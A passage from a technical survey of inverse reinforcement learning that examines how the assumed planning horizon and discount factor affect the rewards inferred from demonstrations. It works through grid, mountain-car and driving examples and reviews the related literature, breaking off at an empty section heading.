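A horizon of 45 was long enough to reach the goal from anywhere relevant, so it stands in for the full-horizon model. It took nearly five times as long to train as h = 6, which is a modest increase for such a large difference in horizon. A full tree 45 moves deep would have about 10²⁷ end points, but a grid of 900 cells has only 40,500 combinations of cell and remaining steps. The model with h = 45 was also the only one to avoid every obstacle. The mistakes at shorter horizons mattered, because the demonstrator's reward function penalizes one obstacle ten times as much as it rewards reaching the blue cell.

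The comparison changed the reward features as well as the horizon. At h = 45 the reward had five features, one for each colour of cell. The shorter horizons used these and five more, the distances to the nearest cell of each colour. The distance to the nearest blue cell already gives much of the information that planning further ahead would provide, and it updates automatically when the blue cell moves. So the experiment does not show how well h = 1 or h = 6 would do with the five colour features alone.

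But the extra features alone were not enough, since the program with h = 0 never reached the goal. A likely reason is that the distance to the blue cell does not indicate which way to go. With h = 1, the program can compare the distances after each possible move.

### Why such short horizons worked

The demonstrator's reward jumps from one cell to the next, and only the blue cell draws the demonstrator toward it. Its long-run value function is much smoother and rises gradually toward the goal. In MacGlashan and Littman's plot, the reward their method learned with h = 6 looked more like the value function than like the demonstrator's reward. A program with this learned reward does not need to plan as far ahead as the goal, because each step in the right direction is already rewarded.

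*Reward shaping* explains why this works. Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever function Φ of the state one chooses. Over a plan of h steps, the additions cancel except at the two ends:

Σ γᵏ [ γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ) ] = γʰ Φ(sₕ) − Φ(s₀), summing over k from 0 to h − 1

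Every plan starts in the same state, so Φ(s₀) does not affect the choice between plans. The other term is a terminal value. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) uses this cancellation to prove that any terminal value can be replaced by an equivalent change to the reward. One step of lookahead is therefore enough when Φ is the true value function, as it was with a perfect terminal value.

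For the driver with γ = 0.8, as before, pulling out gives −3, the fast lane has a long-run value of 5, and being behind the lorry has a long-run value of 1. With these two long-run values as Φ, the shaped reward is −3 + 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 0 for pulling out and 0.8 × 1 − 1 = −0.2 for staying one more second. A driver who looks only one step ahead now pulls out. The difference of 0.2 between the two options is the same as for the full-horizon driver, so the softmax rule gives the same probabilities.

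But the shaped reward for changing lanes is 0 and the original was −3, so it would be misleading to read the shaped reward as what the driver wants. Kim and colleagues try to avoid this by leaving the shaping term out of their reward and assigning everything beyond the horizon to separate critics, although a sufficiently flexible reward function could still learn something similar to the shaping term.

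### Mountain car and lunar lander

The other two experiments had continuous states, which made exact full-horizon planning infeasible, so there was no full-horizon result for comparison. In the first, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. The program learned from one recording made by one of the researchers, then started from the bottom. When the recording included the rocking motion, the car escaped in 107 steps by copying the actions (h = 0), compared with 134 steps with h = 1 and 139 with h = 4. MacGlashan and Littman suggest that the demonstrator had reversed too far, and that looking ahead led the program to reproduce the mistake.

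A second recording started high on the back slope and showed only the final run forward. With this recording, the decision tree and the h = 0 program failed, but the car escaped in 147 steps with h = 1 and 141 with h = 4. The recorded car was slowest on the back slope, so the learned reward was higher for being there at low speed. The car therefore reversed, drove forward until it ran out of momentum, and repeated this until it got out, although the recording did not show this rocking motion.

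In the lunar lander game, the program learned from two recorded flights and then had to fly to a landing pad. A logistic regression landed in 34 steps from an easy starting point, almost exactly repeating one of the recordings, but failed from a distant one. Programs with horizons of h = 1, 3 and 5 landed from the distant point in 242, 115 and 72 steps, after training for 1.67, 4.15 and 29.5 seconds respectively. Most of the improvement came from raising h from 1 to 3, which added about 2.5 seconds of training, while raising it from 3 to 5 added about 25 seconds.

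All three experiments measured how well the learned program performed the task, not how closely it reproduced the recorded actions. The researchers chose each horizon themselves rather than estimating it from the recordings. MacGlashan and Littman proposed the short horizon as a way to save computation. They did not claim that people plan this way, and the demonstrator in the grid experiment certainly did not plan that way.

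### Other ways to save computation

Researchers have also tried to reduce the computation without shortening the horizon. In *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023) propose using shaping to find a reward that has the same optimal policy but takes less planning to optimise. On a 5-by-5 grid, a standard learning program found the best policy sooner with the shaped reward than with the original. But they calculated the shaping from the optimal value function, which would not be available at the start of a real application, and they present the result only as a proof of concept.

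Two methods from 2026 change the loop between reward and policy while keeping the assumption that the demonstrator plans over the full horizon. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes a method that first learns to imitate the demonstrator. In the maximum-entropy model, an action's log-probability and its long-run value change at the same rate as the action varies, so the learned imitation already contains information about the values. The method can therefore train each component once, without alternating between reward and policy. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that avoids solving the planning problem repeatedly by calculating how its solution would shift if the reward changed. Someone who would choose a short horizon only to reduce computation could consider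 either method instead.

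## Fitting continuous motion: short windows and local plans

Tree search suits a demonstrator with a handful of possible actions, but steering and acceleration vary continuously, and a driver adjusts them many times a second. Even if a program allows only ten wheel positions and ten pedal positions, and updates both every tenth of a second, four seconds of driving contain 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible action sequences. Storing intermediate results saves little computation, because two different sequences almost never lead to exactly the same position and speed.

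Most methods for continuous motion start instead from the maximum-entropy model, which makes better trajectories exponentially more likely. If u is the list of controls in a recording and R(u) is the total reward of the resulting trajectory, then

P(u) = exp(R(u)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(R(ũ)) dũ

The integral runs over every list of controls ũ that the driver could have chosen from the same starting point. R(u) is easy to compute by adding up the reward along the recording, but Z, known as the partition function, is hard to compute. A program that left Z out could make the recording look more and more likely by raising the reward of everything, including driving into the lorry. A recording is informative only because its reward is high compared with the rewards of the alternatives, which Z takes into account.

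### A quadratic around the recorded path

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, consider only trajectories close to the recorded one. Near the recorded controls, they replace the total reward with a quadratic:

R(ũ) ≈ R(u) + gᵀ(ũ − u) + ½ (ũ − u)ᵀ H (ũ − u)

The gradient g lists how fast the total reward changes with each control. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the reward curves. The exponential of such a quadratic is a bell curve, and its integral has a known formula. R(u) cancels, leaving

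log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of control values in the recording and the bars denote a determinant.

With a single control and a curvature of −c, the first two terms become −g²/(2c) and ½ log c. The first measures how far the recorded action's reward falls below the top of the fitted parabola. If g = 2 and c = 4, the shortfall is 0.5. It is zero when no small change to the action would have raised the reward. The second favours rewards that drop steeply on both sides of the recorded action. It also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which has no curvature and so makes log c minus infinity.

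The formula does not depend on trajectories far from the recorded one, so the demonstrator only needs to have done better than slight variations on the same path. This is what "locally optimal" means. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that isn't the best. Similarly, a driver who follows a lorry at a steady, comfortable distance may be locally optimal even if overtaking would have been better, because no small change to the pedals puts the car in the next lane. The method can learn from this driver how much a safe gap matters, but little about why the driver did not overtake.

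In one test, a simulated agent moved across a plane with a peak of reward in the middle and four pits around it. When the example paths were only locally optimal, the new method still converged to the right behaviour, while a maximum-entropy method on a grid did not, however many examples it received. But the new method treats every example as only locally optimal, so it extracts less information from examples that are globally optimal.

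The slowest step is solving a system of equations in H, which takes time proportional to the cube of the recording's length. If the program approximates the car's dynamics as linear around the recorded path, the time grows only in proportion to the length. The features must change smoothly, because a penalty that jumps from zero to its full value at a lane marking has no useful gradient.

### Sampling the alternatives

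A quadratic approximation around one trajectory misses other good trajectories. If following and overtaking are equally good, each should get about half the probability, but an approximation fitted around following assigns all of it to following. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, doubt that the approximation is accurate for complex cost functions. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, add that drivers in ordinary traffic may not drive optimally or even nearly so.

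Both use samples instead. Wu and colleagues generate a set of plausible trajectories τ₁, τ₂, … with the same start and goal as the recorded trajectory ξ, and replace the integral with a sum over them:

P(ξ) ≈ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ exp(R(τₘ))

Their program first finds paths that avoid collisions, then smooths them into curves a car could follow. For each path, it computes the fastest speed profile within the limits on acceleration and braking, and uses third-order polynomials to generate variations on that profile. At a junction, it does this separately for yielding and for going first, so the sum includes both decisions.

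The program generates these trajectories once, before fitting begins, and reuses them for every guess at the weights, so the inner loop no longer solves a planning problem. It only recalculates each sample's probability and moves the weights in the direction of the recorded features minus the samples' average features.

The result depends on which trajectories the program generates. If the car yields in 90 of 100 sampled trajectories and goes first in the other ten, and all 100 have the same reward, the formula assigns yielding a probability of 90%. Wu and colleagues reduce this bias by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling so that each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories. They also sample only collision-free paths, so the inferred reward can fit the data without penalizing crashes.

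A shortcut that takes less computation is to compare the recording's features with those of only the best trajectory under the current weights. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier driving method by Kuderer and colleagues (2015) that does this, and note that finding the best trajectory at every pass can be slow when the recordings are long. Xu and colleagues offer both sampling and the single-trajectory method. In their sampling version, the program starts from a list of controls and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the cost, adding a little random noise at each of 64 steps. Without the noise, the same procedure searches for the single best trajectory. They regard sampling as more principled and the single trajectory as a convenient approximation that in effect assumes the demonstrator makes no errors.

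Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) combine the two ideas in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*. They obtain samples by solving a control problem instead of drawing them at random. Each sample is then more informative, so the method needs fewer.

### Planning K steps at a time

All the methods so far plan over the full length of the recording. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) introduces a method that plans only K steps ahead. It uses a sampling-based controller and compares stretches of K steps, whereas MacGlashan and Littman's method of the same name searches a tree and scores single recorded actions.

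The controller is called model predictive path integral control. At each time step, it does the following:

1. Draw many sequences of K controls at random around the current plan.
2. Run each sequence in a simulator, add up the cost of the states it visits, and give cheaper sequences exponentially more weight.
3. Update the cost function by comparing these sequences with what the demonstrator did over the next K steps.
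4. Average the sequences by weight to get a new plan, apply its first control, and start again from the resulting state.

If S is the total state cost of a K-step stretch, θ stands for the parameters of the cost function, and the weights wⱼ add up to one, the update in step 3 is

θ ← θ − (α/λ) [ average of ∇S over the demonstrations − Σ wⱼ ∇S(Vⱼ) ]

Here Vⱼ is the j-th sampled sequence, α is the step size, and λ controls how strongly the weights favour low-cost sequences. The update lowers the cost of states the demonstrator visited and raises the cost of states the controller currently favours. The method needs no record of the demonstrator's controls, because S depends only on states. The penalty on the controls has a fixed form and is not learned.

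The controller plans from the state it has reached itself, which may differ from the demonstrator's state at the same moment. The paper proves that the resulting error grows in proportion to the length of the task, whereas the error from simply copying actions can grow with its square. But the proof assumes that some policy could return the controller to the demonstrator's distribution of states in a single step, and a car that has drifted two metres off its line cannot get back in a tenth of a second.

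The experiments used six simulated tasks, ranging from balancing a pendulum to driving a racing car from raw images. In five of the tasks, the demonstrator was a program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and in the racing task it was a program called WorldModel. The researchers added random noise to the demonstrators' controls. They compared the method with f-IRL, which matches how often the demonstrator visits each state, and with two methods, AIRL and GAIL, that train a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's.

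The measure was the learner's score under the true reward divided by the demonstrator's. Without noise, the new method and f-IRL differed by at most 0.01 on four of the six tasks. The new method did better on the lunar lander (1.05 against 0.76) and the racing car (0.40 against 0.09), although it drove the car much more slowly than the demonstrator did. With the most noise, it scored higher on all six, for example 0.96 against 0.43 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The paper attributes this advantage to the method's explicit model of control noise, so the advantage is not clear evidence for short horizons. Some of the ratios also overstate how well the learner did. On Ant, a four-legged robot, noise cut the demonstrator's score from 5,759 to 253, so a ratio of 0.91 still means very poor performance.

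A separate test varied K on Hopper, where each run lasts 1,000 steps. With K = 5, the score rose quickly but stopped at about 1,100. With K = 20, it passed 3,000 in under a million simulated steps and ended at 3,072. With K = 100, it ended at 3,083 but needed more than ten million steps to stabilise above 3,000. Looking 20 steps ahead was therefore almost as good as looking 100 steps ahead, and took less than a tenth as many simulated steps. For the main experiments, the researchers tried several values of K for each task and settled on horizons of 15 to 40 steps.

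This is good evidence that a short horizon saves computation, but not that it describes the demonstrators, which had learned from experience and were not planning K steps ahead. The flexible cost function, a small neural network, may also have absorbed some of the long-term value, as in MacGlashan and Littman's grid experiment. The paper warns that planning locally may make the learned cost specific to the planner used.

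Two methods from 2025 keep the same controller. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) update the cost after each new piece of demonstration. They avoid the logarithm of Z by minimising an upper bound, which reduces to the cost of the demonstration minus the cost of one sampled trajectory. Averaged over all training episodes, their method scored 0.68 on the mountain car task, against 0.25 for the best of five alternatives using the same controller. On Hopper, the scores were almost equal (0.803 and 0.799). Because the average includes early episodes, it reflects learning speed as well as the final result. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) describes a version that adds a learned terminal value.

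### Window fits and replanning fits

Xu and colleagues cut recordings of traffic on a Los Angeles motorway into five-second blocks, each with one second of history and four seconds of driving to explain. They looked for a cost function under which each four-second stretch is a good complete plan. This is a *window fit*. Levine and Koltun did the same with 13-second stretches of people driving in a simulator. A replanning fit instead starts a new plan at every recorded action.

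The two can lead to different conclusions about the same recording. Suppose a driver is going 20 km/h slower than they would like. Each step carries a penalty of half the square of the speed added, for effort, plus half the square of the shortfall that remains. A driver who looks one step ahead does best to make up half the shortfall. A driver who looks two steps ahead does best to make up 60% now and half of the rest at the next step, which means adding 12 km/h and then 4. If that driver plans again after the first step, still looking two steps ahead, they make up 60% of the remaining 8 km/h, and so add 12 and then 4.8.

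The table gives the probability density of each recording under the two fits, using the correct cost function and a noise parameter of 1.

| Speed added in two steps | Window fit | Replanning fit |
|---|---|---|
| 12, then 4 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 12, then 4.8 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Each fit assigns its own recording about twice the probability it assigns the other one. The fits match on the first action and differ on the second, which the window fit treats as the last step before a deadline. If an analyst used a window fit to estimate the replanning driver's weight on the shortfall, the first action would imply the correct weight of 1 but the second would imply 1.5, so the estimate would fall between the two.

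The size of the problem depends on the manoeuvre. In this example, a driver with three steps left makes up 61.5% of the shortfall, and a driver with unlimited time makes up 61.8%, so in a window of 40 steps only the last two actions would look noticeably different. The problem is worse for manoeuvres whose benefits come late. The earlier driver with a five-second horizon waits two seconds for a van to pass and then overtakes. A five-second window contains only three seconds of the overtaking, so fitting to that window models this driver in the same way as the driver with a deadline, and the manoeuvre looks like a mistake.

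When a demonstrator has a fixed deadline and there is no noise, following the original optimal plan and replanning from each new state produce the same controls, a classical result restated in *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* (2022). A window fit would therefore be appropriate if drivers had a deadline at the end of every window, but the researcher chooses where the windows end, and the driver doesn't know where that is.

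The 2022 method of Xu, Gao and Hsu fits the demonstration in windows, even though its controller replans at every step. The update compares the whole K-step plan with K steps of the demonstration, so the windows overlap.

Researchers sometimes estimate a reward under one planning assumption and use it under another. Landolfi and Dragan learned the weights for their simulated car from examples of driving, using Levine and Koltun's method, which treats each example as a locally optimal plan. The car then used those weights to plan over a receding horizon. This is reasonable if the goal is a car that drives sensibly, and they looked only for "a reasonable value" of the weights. It would be weaker evidence that the weights describe what the people in the examples wanted, or that those people planned as the car did.

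### Learning from first actions

A replanning fit is also possible for continuous controls. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, analyse the case in which the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, and the analyst knows the horizon. They look for the cost function that minimises

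Σ ‖ u⁰(xₜ; θ) − uₜ ‖²

where uₜ is the recorded control in state xₜ, and u⁰(xₜ; θ) is the first control of the best plan from that state. In this setting, the first control has an exact formula, u⁰ = Mx + b, so the program does not need to search or to estimate Z. In the example above, M is 0.6 (with x as the shortfall and u as the speed added) and b is zero.

The formula also limits what we can learn from a recording. With one control and one quantity describing the state, all the driver's actions lie on a straight line, which has only a slope and an intercept, so even an endless recording cannot determine three unknown weights. In general, with m controls and n quantities describing the state, a recording can determine at most m(n + 1) unknowns, or mn if the cost has no linear terms. More data from similar situations may add nothing. When the unknown weights include quadratic ones, a new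 observation is redundant if its state is a linear combination of earlier states with coefficients that add up to one.

Predicting actions is easier than recovering the cost function. Jin and colleagues prove that all cost functions that reproduce the recorded first actions also give the same action in every such combination of recorded states. In the speed example, two recordings with different shortfalls are enough to predict the action for any shortfall, even if several sets of weights fit equally well. An accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right, even when the analyst has the correct planning model and horizon.

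Limits on speed or braking make a receding-horizon controller harder to fit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) describes a way to imitate such a controller by fitting action values that are lowest at the recorded action in each state, which is also a replanning fit. With linear dynamics, quadratic costs and limits of this kind, the controller's true action values are piecewise quadratic, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the horizon. The method fits a single quadratic, so it is likely to be only approximate.

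## Can a horizon shorter than the demonstrator's predict better?

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a model with a shorter horizon can predict better even when the demonstrator plans optimally over a much longer one. Suppose an analyst fits two models to recordings of a driver, one with a five-second horizon and one with a twenty-second horizon, and the five-second model better predicts the driver's actions in a second set of recordings. By their argument, the driver may still be planning much further than five seconds ahead.

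Their explanation is overfitting. A few recordings are compatible with many policies, so a flexible model may learn one that matches every recorded action but is wrong in other situations. If a shorter horizon reduces the number of policies the model can produce, it can learn fewer of these wrong ones. But it may also no longer be able to represent far-sighted behaviour exactly.

Most of their analysis shortens the horizon by lowering the discount factor γ, not by cutting the plan off. The usual conversion is H = 1/(1 − γ), which gives a horizon of 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 steps for γ = 0.9.

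### The error bound

In their main result, Theorem 4.1, the demonstrator acts optimally for a reward between 0 and r_max, with discount factor γ₀. The analyst knows the transitions, has N recorded pairs of states and actions, and fits a reward using an assumed discount factor γ, which is at most γ₀. The loss is the amount by which the fitted policy falls short of the demonstrator's. It uses the demonstrator's own reward and discount factor, and the starting state where the shortfall is largest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

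loss ≤ [2 r_max / (1 − γ)²] · √( log(|S| |Π| / 2δ) / 2N ) + r_max (γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)]

Here |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at the assumed discount factor. The square-root term is the error from estimating the reward with limited data. It shrinks as N grows, and it increases at least a hundredfold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The other term is the error from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. An intermediate value of γ may therefore give the lowest total, and that value rises with the amount of data.

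The part of the bound due to the wrong discount factor simplifies to r_max times the difference between the two values of H. If the true discount factor is 0.99 and the analyst assumes 0.9, it is 100 − 10 = 90 times r_max. The largest possible loss is 100 times r_max, the maximum total discounted reward. With estimation error added, the bound is at least 99.3 times r_max at every assumed discount factor, given 100 states, 100 recorded actions, δ = 5% and only a single policy to choose from. The bound therefore suggests which way to adjust the discount factor when data are scarce, but gives almost no information about how much the adjustment could help.

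In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) criticise an earlier bound of the same form, for planning with a known reward, as loose and as ignoring the problem's structure. For example, if a driver's actions had no effect on later states, planning with a discount factor of 0 would lose nothing, but the bound on the loss would still be 99 times r_max.

The proof of Theorem 4.1 also has a gap. It measures the reward error using actions that appear in the analyst's estimate of the policy but that the demonstrator would never take. No such actions exist, however few recordings the analyst has, because this demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. The difficulty is that many rewards fit the same recordings. The proof shows that one of them is close to the true reward, but an algorithm may choose another. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this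 possibility in the appendices of a longer version, first posted in 2023. Those appendices also derive an error bound that grows with √N, but the theorem requires one that shrinks.

### Does a smaller discount factor rule out policies?

The overfitting argument depends on |Π|, the number of policies that can be optimal, growing with the discount factor. Xu and colleagues state that only one policy can be optimal at a discount factor of 0, and that nearly all policies can be optimal as it approaches 1. A 10-by-10 grid with nine actions has 9¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁹⁵, so |Π| would grow from 1 to nearly that number.

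But as with planning depth, the discount factor makes no difference if the reward can be any function of state and action. A reward of 1 for the action that a policy chooses in each state, and 0 for every other action, makes that policy optimal at every discount factor, including 0.

Xu and colleagues recognise that the count would be meaningless if rewards were unrestricted, so they allow only rewards under which each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. They call this condition mild because it only excludes ties. The reward just described has no ties, so it meets the condition. But their proof for a discount factor of 0 requires a stronger condition, that the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is the same under every reward the analyst considers. The analyst would have to know in advance which action gives the driver the highest immediate reward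 in every traffic situation.

Even this stronger condition only separates a discount factor of 0 from all the others. The earlier lorry driver has γ = 0.8 and pulls out. If we add seven times the long-run value of each state (1 behind the lorry, 5 in the fast lane) to the rewards there, staying gives 7 instead of 0, pulling out gives 4 instead of −3, and the fast lane gives 36 per second instead of 1. Staying behind the lorry still has the higher immediate reward, so a driver with a discount factor of 0 stays. But a driver with a discount factor of 0.1 pulls out, as the driver with 0.8 does, because pulling out is worth 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 8 and staying is worth 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.8.

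The same construction works for any policy and any two discount factors above 0. To move from γ to γ′, the analyst adds (γ/γ′ − 1)V(s) to the reward of every action in state s, which leaves the differences between actions in that state unchanged. The number of policies therefore jumps once, when the discount factor rises above 0, and then stays constant.

A lower discount factor can rule out policies only if something else limits the reward, such as a small number of features or a cap on its size. If rewards in the example were capped at 5, the analyst would have to divide all of them by 7.2. The advantage of pulling out would then fall from 0.2 to 0.03, too small to have much effect on a driver who follows the softmax rule with σ = 1.

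The original argument avoids this problem by holding the reward fixed. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that knows the reward but has to estimate the transitions from data. It counts the policies that could be optimal for that reward under some set of transitions. At a discount factor of 0 there is only one, provided no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward. Near 1, for almost any reward, there are at least |A|^(|S| − 2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Jiang and colleagues point out that every policy could be optimal at every discount factor if the reward could vary too, and in inverse reinforcement learning it does. They also prove a bound for unknown rewards, but the bound requires the agent to observe samples of the reward, and recordings of drivers contain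 none.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. With data from 5 to 50 short trajectories, the best discount factor for planning averaged less than 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. They found a similar pattern with an actual cut-off on the planning horizon. In a simulated rock-collecting task, a planner did best at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated trajectories per decision rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

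A low discount factor helps here because it makes the agent rely less on its own predictions. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that lowering the discount factor gives the same policy as leaving it unchanged and mixing the estimated transitions with a uniform distribution. Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 is equivalent to keeping 0.99 and assuming that every step has a one-in-eleven chance of ending in a uniformly random state. This assumption allows for errors in the model and is unrelated to how far ahead the demonstrator looks.

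### The grid experiments

Xu and colleagues tested their idea on four tasks, with ten randomly generated environments for each. In two, the demonstrator received a reward of 1 at goal cells and 0 elsewhere. One of these used a 10-by-10 grid with four goals, and the other a 15-by-15 grid with six. In the other two tasks, rewards depended on coloured objects in or near each cell of a 10-by-10 grid. Every state had nine actions, with a 10% chance of a random move.

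They adapted two methods, beginning with Ng and Russell's linear programming method. Here the demonstrator planned with a discount factor of 0.99, and the researchers chose the assumed discount factor by *cross-validation*:

1. Draw 20 candidate discount factors at random between 0 and 0.99.
2. For each candidate, fit a reward to 80% of the recorded pairs of states and actions.
3. Keep the candidate whose policy disagrees with the demonstrator least often on the other 20%.

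They then counted the states in the whole grid, recorded or not, where the fitted policy and the demonstrator chose different actions. On all four tasks, the discount factor chosen by cross-validation gave fewer of these errors than the true value of 0.99. Because every candidate was below 0.99, the evidence for a shorter horizon is the lower error count rather than the chosen value itself.

Cross-validation also did nearly as well as an "oracle" that trained on all the recorded pairs and chose the discount factor by checking every state in the grid. This is impressive given how little data cross-validation may have. With only 20 recorded actions, four remain for comparing the candidates, so the number of errors can take only five values and many candidates will tie. Jiang and colleagues warned that cross-validation can be biased when it calculates a policy's value in a model estimated from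 a small validation set. Xu and colleagues avoided that source of bias by comparing actions directly.

The best discount factor was high with the fewest recordings, fell sharply as the researchers added more, and then rose gradually. The overfitting argument predicts the later rise but not the early fall. Xu and colleagues suggest that when most states are missing from the recordings, planning further ahead helps the model infer what to do in nearby unrecorded states, and that this benefit outweighs the overfitting. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that shortening the horizon is poor advice when data are scarcest.

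It is also unclear whether the improvement came from reducing the kind of overfitting described in the theorem. The linear program learns one reward per state, so all actions in a state have the same immediate reward, which violates the theorem's condition. However, the program also caps the size of the rewards and requires the demonstrated action to be better than the others by a minimum margin, so a lower discount factor may still rule out some policies. The theorem does not cover this effect.

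Another possible cause is the way the program handles states missing from the recordings. It has no data on what the demonstrator would do there, so it sets the probability of every next state to zero and counts no reward beyond that point. A higher discount factor gives more weight to these missing future rewards. If this is why high discount factors did worse, the explanation is closer to the one in Jiang and colleagues' work, where inaccurate transitions make long plans worse.

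The researchers also removed the penalty on large rewards from Ng and Russell's method, to isolate the effect of the horizon. Penalties of this kind are a standard way to reduce overfitting. In ordinary reinforcement learning, *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a lower discount factor performed similarly to L2 regularisation, a common penalty of this type, on small problems with a separate value for each state. The grid experiments therefore do not show whether a shorter horizon would still help if the penalty were restored.

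The other method was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with the horizon as a real cut-off and no discounting. The true horizon was 20 steps. Shorter horizons again gave fewer errors, but the comparison changed the data as well as the horizon. Xu and colleagues explain in the appendices that they generated new demonstrations of matching length for each horizon, because cutting long demonstrations into overlapping pieces would underrepresent the final states. They kept the total number of recorded steps the same. With 100 steps, a horizon of 20 gives five demonstrations, each from its own random starting point, and a horizon of 5 gives 20. But an analyst with a fixed set of recordings gains no new starting points by shortening the horizon.

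### Separating short-sighted drivers from scarce data

Long horizons do not always require more data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for a method closely related to maximum entropy, the squared error in the estimated reward parameters falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In favourable settings, the method's error rates do not depend on the horizon. Shortening the horizon can also do harm. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes lowering the discount factor as infeasible in ordinary reinforcement learning when a task is long and rewards are sparse. Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by learning a reward that favours each step toward the goal, as MacGlashan and Littman's method did on their grid.

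The demonstrators in the grid experiments planned over the long horizon by design, yet a model with a shorter horizon predicted their actions better. A real driver's recordings could give the same result for the same reason, so the analyst with the five-second model needs further evidence that the driver looks five seconds ahead. One test is to refit the model with more recordings. If the driver does look five seconds ahead, and the rest of the model is right, the best-fitting horizon should settle near five seconds. If five seconds did better only because of overfitting, the best-fitting horizon should eventually lengthen, although it may first shorten, as it did on the grids.

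A more direct test is to simulate a driver who looks twenty seconds ahead, generate as many recordings as the real data set contains, and run the same cross-validation on them. If cross-validation also selects five seconds for the simulated driver, selecting five seconds for the real driver is not evidence of a short planning horizon.

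## What the inferred reward means when the assumed horizon is wrong

As the first lorry example showed, an analyst who assumes the wrong horizon can badly misjudge how much a driver minds changing lanes. Suppose a driver follows a lorry for a whole journey and never overtakes. Pulling out carries an unknown penalty c, and the fast lane is worth 1 unit in each later second. Two models fit this behaviour perfectly but give very different lower bounds on c. With a three-second horizon and no discounting, overtaking gains 2, so c must be more than 2. With an unlimited horizon and a discount factor of 0.99, overtaking gains 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, so c must be more than 99.

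The difference matters when someone uses the reward for another purpose. Suppose the driver really looks three seconds ahead and c is 3. The driver then minds a lane change no more than losing three seconds in the fast lane, but an automated car that used the far-sighted estimate would stay behind a lorry for ninety seconds to avoid one.

### Many planners fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this. They call any rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, and show that for every reward and every policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Without an assumption about planning, a recording of careful driving is therefore compatible with a driver who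 wants to crash but always chooses the actions least likely to cause one.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. One of the simplest explanations pairs a planner that considers only the immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else. This is a receding-horizon planner with h = 1, so the shortest possible horizon can always explain the behaviour. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise it instead of maximising it gives an explanation that is about as simple as the original but attributes the opposite preferences to the person. The argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the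 analyst must add "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which no amount of observation can supply.

Treating the driver as a receding-horizon planner is a strong assumption of this kind, and it rules out the driver who wants to crash but is too incompetent to do it. But it does not determine the length of the horizon because, as in Rawat and Rust's example, for any horizon there is some reward that reproduces the driver's choices. The discount factor has the same problem, so economists usually fix it in advance at a plausible value such as 0.95, as Abbring and Daljord (2018) explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

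The analyst also has to decide whether a short horizon is a mistake or a preference. A driver might look only three seconds ahead because planning is hard, or because they don't care about anything that happens later. The recordings could be identical in the two cases, but a car that planned further ahead would serve the driver who finds planning hard and impose a different preference on the other.

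### When a small error in the discount factor matters

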